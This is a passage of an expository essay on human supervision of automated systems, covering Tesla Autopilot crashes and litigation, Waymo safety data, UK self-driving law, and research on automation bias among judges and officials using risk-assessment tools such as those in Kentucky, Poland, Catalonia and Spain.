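The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 211 of the 467 crashes it analysed, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving it let them hand over. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings through a software update, but crashes continued, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Because the investigation looked only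 at crashes, its figures can't show whether drivers using Autopilot crash more or less often than other drivers.

The Benavides case led to an award of damages for one such crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) that the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

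In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. Tesla had argued that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

The main dispute on appeal is whether a driver's recklessness relieves the manufacturer of liability. The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, arguing that such large punitive damages discourage useful inventions. The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

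### How long drivers take to resume control

Some cars let drivers look away until the system signals them to take over, so they depend on how quickly drivers can respond. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. But a warning period should not be based on the average, because it must be long enough for the slowest drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without an emergency and recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been busy with another task took longer, and their times varied more.

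Drivers take back the wheel within a few seconds but may need much longer to drive as well as before. Merat and colleagues (2014), again in a simulator, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds before their steering was steady. Bainbridge's operators avoided this period of unsteady control by arriving early.

### Cars with nobody to take over

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo claims they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers over the same distance.

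Waymo compiled those figures itself. Its crash counts come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it estimates the human rate from police reports and mileage in the same areas. Because people often don't report crashes, it adjusts the human injury figures by 32 per cent, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo has not yet driven far enough to give a separate figure for fatal crashes.

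This comparison depends heavily on the estimated crash rate for human drivers. In an earlier edition of its data, Waymo reported 0.58 injury crashes per million miles for its cars in Phoenix and 0.88 in San Francisco, compared with 2.04 and 7.91 for human drivers. The cars did slightly worse in San Francisco, but their advantage looks much bigger there because the human estimate is almost four times as high. Dense traffic may explain the higher human rate, but any error in estimating that rate directly affects the headline percentage.

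An independent study reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, the driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than human drivers, though the sample was small.

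ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) explains that the researchers went through 736 incidents involving several companies and kept the 22 per cent they judged a human driver would have reported. Only Waymo had volunteered its mileage, so they couldn't work out a crash rate for its competitors. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether other companies' driverless cars also crash less often than human drivers.

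Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) includes other objections. Some critics point out that the human average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from newer equipment. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that combined totals can work as publicity and play down unusual failures and traffic jams.

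These comparisons also leave out the arrangement most relevant here, because they compare a car with no driver to a person driving, not to the same car with an attentive supervisor. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the roads where they operate, but it doesn't show whether a person behind the wheel would catch further errors or add some.

When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a request to remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a route while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo doesn't rely on them to prevent a collision in the next second, which was the Uber operator's job. Remote help can be delayed when many cars need it at once. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, cars sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic.

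By late 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary service in some US cities, though still a small one. Clubic counted more than 4,000 Waymo cars in 15 cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. All the driverless miles in Waymo's safety data equal about 0.009 per cent of the miles Americans drive in a year. Where the cars drive, and in what conditions, also still matters. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how the cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026).

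Private cars with automated driving still mostly rely on a human driver to supervise. Tesla has sold its more advanced system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", meaning that the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

### Moving liability away from the driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with that responsibility. It applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. She is still responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts.

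A company, often the manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives. If the vehicle breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. Managers can face criminal charges if the company conceals or falsifies safety information. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for dealing with problems. Victims receive compensation separately, under an Act of 2018. The insurer pays for damage that an insured car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

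The immunity ends if the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and she doesn't do so in the time allowed. The system must therefore give her a warning she can perceive and enough time to respond, keep driving in the meantime, and deal safely with any failure to respond. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. A driver whose car only assists her gets no immunity under the Act, however well it steers. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could make people think it drives itself.

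## Does the comparison with autopilots and cars hold for courts and agencies?

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, advised developers of court software to aim for "the autopilot, not the self-driving car". He wanted software to take over routine motions and judges to keep the hard cases, much as an autopilot flies most of a flight and leaves emergencies to the pilot. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he called a fully "self-driving court" far-fetched and undesirable, but thought software that assists judges was plausible, and perhaps desirable if courts used it well.

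Wu started from the premise that judges have too many disputes to decide them all properly. Courts already cope through plea bargains, private arbitration and class actions. He took his model from Facebook, where software blocked known terrorist videos before anyone saw them, while a complaint about an offensive joke could eventually reach a person. He thought courts should have started by using software for filing and routine motions, rather than for bail and sentencing, which can change someone's life.

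One of Wu's reasons, that software could do little more than follow rules and copy patterns, is dated now that language models draft whole rulings. His other reason has held up better. He told Fitch that people can judge a self-driving car by its accidents and a diagnosis by its accuracy, but have no comparable measure of justice.

Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University warned of "the ironies of automation law" and urged policymakers to treat people and machines as interdependent, as engineers had learned to do decades earlier. Her use of aviation is less reassuring than Wu's. He sees leaving the difficult moments to the pilot as a strength, whereas Bainbridge saw it as the source of the problem.

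### Weapons and surgical robots

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, looked to autonomous weapons and surgical robots for lessons that could apply to judges. They adapted one scale for weapons and borrowed another for surgery, then proposed a third for courts. The table lines up the three scales by who decides.

| Who decides | Weapons | Surgical robots | Courts |
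|---|---|---|---|
| Person, with or without help | L1–L2: person chooses the target, at L2 from a program's suggestions | L0–L2: robot obeys, corrects movements or does a set task | L0: judge decides with a program's support |
| Machine proposes, person approves | L3: person approves the target | L3: surgeon approves or picks a plan | L1: judge must justify any departure from the proposal |
| Machine, subject to a person | L4: supervisor can stop the attack | L4: surgeon supervises the whole operation | L2: decision binds, but a person checks it if a party asks |
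| Machine alone | L5 | L5 | L3: decision binds and is final |

In the third row, a soldier or surgeon watches the machine while it acts, whereas in the court version nobody checks the program's decision unless a party asks. At the court's L1, a judge must write reasons for disagreeing with the program but not for agreeing, which gives the judge an incentive to agree.

Amoroso and Tamburrini set three conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about weapons. A person must act as a fail-safe, able to prevent or correct the machine's errors. Somebody must always be responsible for a harmful decision. And decisions about people's freedom, welfare and property must come from a moral agent rather than an artificial one.

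Evidence from cockpits and cars is directly relevant to the fail-safe condition, which depends on whether supervisors can catch errors. Neither the moral-agent condition nor Chandrachud's case for human judges depends on that evidence.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would hold a surgeon liable if she neglected her duty to supervise and could have prevented the harm by supervising properly. Under that rule, an officer given 2.4 minutes for a check that takes ten should not be blamed, because her employer made the duty impossible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and argues that the law should not make that person a scapegoat.

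Their comparison of two surgical robots may be the most useful part for lawyers. ROBODOC mills bone, which is rigid and easy to measure. STAR, an experimental robot, stitches pig intestine, which moves with breathing and blood flow. Both are at the same level of automation because they carry out set tasks under supervision, but STAR needs much closer attention. In a benefits office, software that adds up wages and software that judges whether two claimants live as a couple could share a level, but the second would need far more supervision.

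### Time, and what happens when the system stops

The pilots of Air France 447 had only minutes to save the aircraft. Crootof (2019) points out in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that a court doesn't need superhuman speed and can pause a case until somebody has solved the problem. A judge who finds a draft odd can adjourn and ask for the documents. Being able to pause strongly favours legal review, and it means the danger of a human having to take over suddenly mostly doesn't carry over to law.

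The danger of inattention also applies to courts and agencies. An officer who reads hundreds of correct drafts in a row is in much the same position as the Uber operator in Tempe. A case may also last for months while the person responsible spends only minutes on it. *Keep humans on the bench* (Kralik, 2026), a retired judge's article on courts that are experimenting with AI-generated rulings, raises concerns about the push for efficiency. If a court uses the time it saves to hear more cases, its judges may have no more time to check each draft.

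Legal software can usually stop and leave things as they are, whereas an airliner can't stop in mid-air and a car that stops may block the road. This again favours automation in law, provided that the person affected can wait without harm. If overpayment software fails, the agency can delay its demand for £225 without leaving anyone short of money. But if the software that handles new claims fails, someone with no income has to wait for money, and a stalled bail decision may leave someone in a cell.

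*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) treats a return to the last stable state as the counterpart of a car stopping safely. For an agency, this could mean continuing to pay existing claimants until an officer has looked at the file. New claimants have no such state, so they need another default, such as a provisional payment.

### Independent evidence and appeals

Judges are better placed than pilots or drivers to check an automated system's output against independent evidence, at least when both sides take part and have competent help. A pilot can compare instruments, and a driver can look at the road. A judge has a written file that doesn't change while she reads it and, unlike a pilot, hears from two opposing sides with strong reasons to point out mistakes.

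Agency proceedings usually have no opposing side, so an officer who doubts the software's data, as in the overpayment case, must ask for the payslips herself.

Courts could lose some of their advantage. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes a "Judicial Analysis" tool from Westlaw, the legal research service, that appears to be designed on the assumption that judges will have AI analysis of the briefs. A judge who reads the analysis instead of the briefs relies on software to learn both sides' arguments. If the lawyers used the same software to write the briefs, they and the judge may all have missed the same relevant case.

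Law also has the advantage that a wrong decision can be reversed on appeal, unlike a crash. But an appellant has to say what went wrong. Crootof suggests that if AI errors are hard to identify, decisions may become impossible to appeal, or courts may have to develop new grounds of appeal. Even a successful appeal can't undo time already spent in custody.

### Mistakes that look like correct decisions

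A wrongly refused claim is harder to notice than a car crash because the letter looks exactly like a correct refusal. Some legal mistakes are still easy to prove once somebody checks, while other decisions have no agreed answer. The payslips, for example, are enough to prove that the claimant with the late April wages owes nothing.

People can disagree about how to enforce even a speed limit. Crootof describes an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which programmers wrote software to enforce New York speed limits. One group was told to follow the letter of the law and another its intent. In the same driving scenario, the letter group's programs issued 498.33 tickets on average and the intent group's issued 1.50. The programmers differed over how to treat small excesses and sensor error, and whether to count several readings as one offence. Programmers with the same instructions also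 disagreed widely: the standard deviation within the letter group was 453.42, nearly as large as the average. To measure these programs' error rates, someone would first have to decide how many tickets were correct.

Courts and agencies also get poor feedback on their decisions. A driver who brakes late finds out at once, while a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it because the claimant gives up. A judge who releases a defendant may learn that he missed his court date, but if she keeps him in custody, nobody can find out whether he would have come. Appeals give a skewed picture of errors, since people seldom complain about money they shouldn't have received.

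Without feedback, a supervisor can't learn when to trust the machine. Crootof notes that people learn this by working with a system repeatedly, and that experimenting is hard when someone's liberty is at stake. A judge needs to see the software fail sometimes, but litigants shouldn't be harmed so that she can learn from its mistakes.

A badly coded rule repeats its mistake in every similar case, as MCAS put the same flaw into a whole fleet, whereas a tired official's mistake affects one claimant. But a large number of cases also lets an agency measure errors that nobody complains about. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and asks experts to redo 400 of them, picked at random. If 20 are wrong, the error rate is probably about 5 per cent, give or take 2 percentage points. This method works well for benefit calculations but much less well for decisions on which the experts disagree.

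### Decisions that make law

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) points out that even at the highest level of driving automation, a person chooses the destination. A court that sets a precedent helps choose the destination, because its decision affects what later courts will do, whereas a car doesn't change the rules of the road by turning left. Wu told Fitch that commercial disputes that go to court could usually be decided either way, so the quality of a decision often depends on how well its reasoning works as a rule for future cases, which nothing like a crash count can measure.

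Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that case law would stagnate. A system that learns from old decisions can apply them uniformly, but they think it can't revise them as society changes. Crootof has a similar concern, which she calls lock-in: translating a rule into code makes it harder to change, and the common law is already slow to change.

These warnings came before courts had language models, which can take account of a new statute if someone supplies the text. That makes updating easier, but someone still has to decide whether to abandon an old precedent. This is a strong reason not to automate an appeal court, but a much weaker reason not to automate a wage calculation, which sets no precedent. Even with wage calculations, whoever changes the code changes the rule for every claimant, perhaps without any public argument.

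### Who chose the machine

For most public decisions, the affected person's consent can't justify the use of a machine, because that person can't go elsewhere. A benefit claimant can't take her claim to another agency, and a defendant can't pick a different criminal court. Tesla drivers chose to buy their cars, and Waymo passengers can take a bus instead, but the woman who died in Tempe had no more choice than the claimant or the defendant.

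Two companies that agree to use an AI arbitrator are in a different position. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider letting a machine make the final decision only about rights that people are free to give up, such as a claim for money, and only with everyone's informed consent. The consent has to be real, and that is doubtful when it is part of standard terms that a consumer must accept. Wu notes that critics already make a similar complaint about compulsory arbitration.

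### What would an operating domain be in law?

A court could limit its software by type of claim, amount and form of evidence, as carmakers limit a driverless car to certain roads. Crootof cites a 2019 press report of an Estonian plan for software to decide contract claims of up to €7,000 from uploaded documents, with an appeal to a human judge. Whether or not it was carried out, the plan is an example of how a court could combine the three limits.

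Amoroso and Tamburrini would write such limits as rules based on the task, the area of law and how the software works. An order for a small payment might need little human control. Decisions about liberty or family relationships would need L0 or at most L1, and using unpredictable methods such as deep learning would also call for a level closer to L0. They class the admissibility of evidence as routine. That seems too quick, because a ruling that excludes a confession can end a prosecution.

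Software can easily check whether a claim is below €7,000. Recognising a case that meets every stated limit but still needs a person is much harder. For example, the signature on the contract may be forged, or the defendant may have failed to reply because she was in hospital. The fact that makes a case unusual is often missing from the file.

Wu describes several ways a case can be hard, and they call for different ways of referring it to a person. If the stakes are high, a simple rule can send the case to a judge, for example whenever someone could go to prison. If the difficulty lies in the context, the software may not detect it. Wu's example is "I'm going to kill my husband", which is often a figure of speech, and a program that can't distinguish that from a real threat has no basis for referring the case. If legal principles conflict, someone usually has to argue the point.

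Wu suggests modeling the choice of cases on certiorari, the procedure the US Supreme Court uses to decide which appeals to hear. He leaves open whether people or machines should choose. Requests from the parties would catch some cases that software misses, but people without lawyers may not know they have anything to ask for.

Software can also refer files that look unlike past cases to a person, but this test can fail too. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite an experiment in which a program labeled a school bus an ostrich after a change to a few pixels that was invisible to a person. A program can similarly misjudge whether a case is ordinary.

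An agency could reread some of the files that the software didn't refer, but it would have to read a lot of them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are unusual enough to need a person, and the software refers 1,000 claims, including 400 of those 500. The other 100 are among the 9,000 unreferred files, or about one in 90. An auditor who rereads 300 of these files would expect to find only about three, and might conclude that the software works well even though it missed a fifth of the claims that needed a person.

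The agency also needs enough staff to handle the cases that leave the operating domain, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* requires of any system at this level. If a large employer's payroll failed, thousands of claims might do so on the same day, and the claimants would have to wait, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

### Which lessons carry over

The difficulty of monitoring is the part of the comparison that best fits courts and agencies, because it comes from long runs of correct output, which a good drafting program would also produce. Judges may still resist the machine more than pilots do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that risk scores have at most a very modest effect and argues that this should calm fears of automation bias. But finished drafts could have a larger effect, because a judge can simply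 sign one, whereas a risk score is only one of the things a judge weighs.

Judges would probably lose skill to automation, as pilots did. Crootof cites reporting that pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots were introduced. Wu wants to free judges from routine cases, but new judges learn from those cases. If software handles them, courts will need to give judges another way to practise before they face hard cases.

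Half-automation can therefore be the worst arrangement in law, as it can on the road. An officer who must approve every decision that software drafts may be too bored to catch the errors and too out of practice to correct them, yet still take the blame. As with the overpayment notices, software that only gathers evidence or refers doubtful files might do better. Crootof and colleagues call one form of badly planned half-automation the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for what an algorithm can't do, without asking how the two will work together.

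A safety record like Waymo's would do much less to justify automation in law. Suppose a program reached the same result as tribunal judges in 98 of 100 old housing cases. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, argues that tests of this kind don't measure how automation would change people's use of the courts. Landlords might bring far more claims if each took a minute, and tenants might stop defending them if they thought nobody was listening, but the old cases can't show either effect. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that accuracy may not be a judicial system's most important goal, so even a perfect match would leave open whether the program should decide.

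## Do judges and officials check what the machine recommends?

A court or agency that wants to show that its staff check the machine's recommendations can easily calculate an agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, but this rate is hard to interpret.

In the earlier example, a system drafted 1,000 decisions and got 50 of them wrong. A perfect checker would change those 50, so her rate of agreement with the machine would be 95 per cent, only five percentage points lower than that of someone who approved every draft without looking.

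The most informative figure is how many of the 50 errors the reviewer catches. Measuring this takes a lot of work, because somebody has to work out the right answers independently. An auditor who reopened 100 of these cases would expect to find about five machine errors. If the reviewer had caught three of the five, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent.

Laboratory researchers plant errors in the recommendations, so they know which ones are wrong. Researchers who study real courts seldom know this, so they usually measure whether decisions changed after the court started using the machine. A change is evidence that the machine influenced decisions, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the recommendations.

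### Planted errors

The best-known laboratory experiment is by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They published it in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail.

Eighty students operated a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

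Skitka distinguishes two errors that such an aid can cause. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't detect it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

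These figures mean that students with the aid responded correctly to fewer than half of the 12 events on which it failed, while students without it got nearly all 12 right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the difference should cause alarm about modern cockpit design.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They got 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for the others, because the aid alerted them to many events they would otherwise have missed. On these figures, the aid would have had to fail on about a fifth of events before the students were better off without it, assuming they relied on a worse aid just as much. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still improve results on average. In a benefits office, a better average would not help the claimants whose cases the machine got wrong, and they are the ones who need the officer to check.

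The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that asking officials whether they trust their software would be a poor way to find out whether they check it.

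### Does instruction or expertise help?

Skitka's team then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second that they must, and a third about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Only the explanation of the errors had a clear effect. Students who heard it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students who could verify the instructions but were given no other help. Students who were ordered to verify followed 3.31, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The on-screen reminder and the second person made no detectable difference, and none of the measures reduced errors of omission. Public offices also commonly use a second person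 as a safeguard. In the study, each student's partner had multiplication problems to do as well, much as a second official usually has her own files.

Raja Parasuraman, who helped devise the four-stage model of automation, later reviewed this research with Dietrich Manzey. They concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's results suggest that training can help a little, since one kind of training reduced one kind of error, though it fell far short of eliminating it.

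Parasuraman and Manzey explain the bias largely through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They may even look at contrary evidence without taking it in. If this is right, an official's workload matters at least as much as her attitude to computers.

Professional pilots made the same errors in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. In a simulator, 25 airline pilots missed about half of the failures that the automation didn't report. When it falsely reported an engine fire, nearly all of the pilots who got the message shut down the engine.

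Radiologists with long experience were somewhat better at resisting wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced group was right about 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced group about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent, so even the most experienced radiologists got most of those cases wrong.

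None of these people were deciding legal cases. A judge usually has no second task to do at the same time and can spend an afternoon on a difficult file, so she should be less prone to errors that come from divided attention. An officer with 200 drafts to approve in a day is much closer to Skitka's students. Another difference is that the aid in the simulator told students exactly what to do, whereas the software that judges have used longest gives them a number.

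### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky is a good place to see what judges do with that number. The state has used some form of pretrial risk assessment since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, an account of research by one of the bank's economists. In 2011 a law made the assessment mandatory and made release without a money payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk of missing court or committing another crime. Judges could still require money if they gave a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

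Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, evaluated the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a network of progressive lawyers, gives the main figures. If judges had followed the default every time, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 per cent. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 per cent of these defendants, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time.

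Even the small gain faded as judges went back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of it had gone by the beginning of 2016. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges who ignored them faced no penalty.

These figures are evidence against the theory that people obey whatever a computer recommends, but they don't show that the judges checked the recommendations carefully. A judge who sets the same bail for every burglary would override many recommendations without considering any of them.

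They also don't show that the recommendations had no influence. Alex Albright, the economist whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes, found a way to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a risk score. Kentucky judges already received risk scores before the 2011 law, which added a recommendation but left the scores unchanged. If judges use the software only for information, the law should not have changed their decisions, because it gave them no new information about the defendant.

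Albright estimates that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail by 50 per cent. Judges could still have overridden such recommendations often. If they had previously been lenient with 20 in every 100 defendants, a 50 per cent increase would bring the number to 30, and they would still have chosen something stricter for the other 70. The release rate could also have changed little, since some defendants who were now released without paying would previously have paid for their release.

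Albright attributes this to the protection a recommendation gives the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but she is likely to face less blame if she was following official advice. This makes the Kentucky result in one respect more worrying than ordinary automation bias, since a judge could understand the software perfectly, disagree with it, and still follow it to protect herself. In Kentucky the protection favoured release, but advice to detain might protect judges in the same way.

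### Uneven overrides

Albright found that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges had interpreted a moderate score as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

Judges clearly treated defendants with the same score differently, but this doesn't prove that they were prejudiced in each case. Those defendants can differ in ways the score doesn't record, and a judge may be responding to those differences. Stevenson's own evaluation found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she had allowed for differing regional trends within the state.

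An experiment found a similar pattern for wealth. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written description of a drug case, randomly varying whether the defendant was poor or comparatively well off and whether the file included a risk assessment. With the assessment, the share of judges who would imprison the better-off defendant fell from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent, while the share who would imprison the poor defendant rose from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the poor defendants had done something worse, but the case was hypothetical, so the effect may differ in size in a courtroom.

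A simple agreement rate would not show whether a judge overrides the machine more often for some groups than for others. A judge who overrides 20 per cent of lenient recommendations overall could be overriding 20 per cent for each of two equal-sized groups, or 10 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other.

Virginia gives judges a risk score at sentencing. For certain drug and property offences, the state recommended alternatives to prison for the offenders with the lowest scores. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges often departed from the recommendations, especially to be lenient with young people.

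The Virginia judges had an understandable reason for overriding the tool when defendants were young. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a statistical tool gives them high scores, but many judges think youth makes a person less blameworthy. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may fully accept the prediction but think other things matter too. An override therefore doesn't show that the judge thought the prediction was wrong.

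In *Judging Risk* (2020), the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan write that American states have made risk assessments advisory, and that criminal justice largely lacks the regulations that other areas of law would have, such as standards for judicial review of how a judge uses the assessments. Because no rule sets how much weight a judge should give a score, large differences between judges are to be expected.

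Judges may also be thinking of their reputation. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial release, starts from the observation that scores look objective but can misrepresent risk, which undermines the legitimacy of both the score and the official who relies on it. That gives judges a reason to keep some distance from the tool, whereas Albright's finding that official advice gives judges cover from blame suggests a reason to follow it. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how well regarded the tool is locally.

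Someone may also have changed a score before it reaches the judge. Sarah Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system and observed it in eight American jurisdictions. She found that pretrial officers, who administer the assessments, have discretion to override them too. A judge who agrees with what she takes to be the machine's result may therefore be agreeing with a pretrial officer's decision.

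### Job centres, prisons and police stations

Outside the courts, officials seem to depart from the machine's recommendations much less often. The extreme case is the Polish job centres that used software to sort unemployed people into three categories. Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), reported that advisers changed the result in 0.58 per cent of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, the Polish civil liberties group that published the report, blamed the low rate on heavy caseloads, pressure from managers and a belief that the process was objective.

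In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending violently or breaking the conditions of a temporary release. The assessment informs decisions about leave and parole. According to Spanish press accounts, staff change about 3 per cent of the results.

Spain's police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a level of risk that determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer can raise the level if they think it is too low. In 2024 The New York Times reported that officers accepted the software's result about 95 per cent of the time.

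| System | What the person decides | How often people depart from the machine | Who enters the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky risk assessment | Judge sets bail | About two-thirds of low- and moderate-risk cases, for the median judge | Pretrial officer |
| Polish profiling | Adviser sets category of help | 0.58 per cent | Adviser, after an interview |
| RisCanvi | Prison staff set risk level | About 3 per cent | Prison staff |
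| VioGén | Police officer sets risk level | About 5 per cent | Police officer |

The 95 per cent agreement rate for VioGén matches that of the perfect checker in the 1,000-case example, but the rate alone can't show whether the software was right 95 per cent of the time and the officers caught the other 5 per cent. Other evidence is troubling. The same newspaper reported on an official review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

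Killings are rare and most women who report violence get one of the lower ratings, so some of these women will be killed even if the ratings are as good as anyone could make them. Finding out how many of the 55 women's cases an alert officer should have caught would require reviewing what the police knew at the time. But an officer could have raised the rating in every one of those cases, so the power to override was not enough by itself.

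The last column of the table suggests one reason the override rates differ so much. In the three European systems, the person who reviews the result also supplied the answers behind it. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may already have answered the doubtful questions in a way that produces a high rating, which leaves the officer with nothing to override. A Polish adviser could likewise reach the category she wanted by recording an interview answer differently. Agreement of this kind might reflect a good deal of human judgment, but nobody can inspect that judgment. A Kentucky judge, by contrast, receives a finished assessment from someone else and can disagree only by overriding it.

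Overriding the machine is also easier for some of these officials than for others. A Kentucky judge could do it with a few words and did not have to answer to anyone in particular, while some Polish advisers had managers who forbade changes.

### Advice that people already believe

To tell whether people are responding to the machine or to advice in general, researchers have to compare the same advice from a machine and from a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands that did this.

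Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after seeing evidence of each teacher's performance and a prediction that contradicted some of that evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Two further experiments gave the same result.

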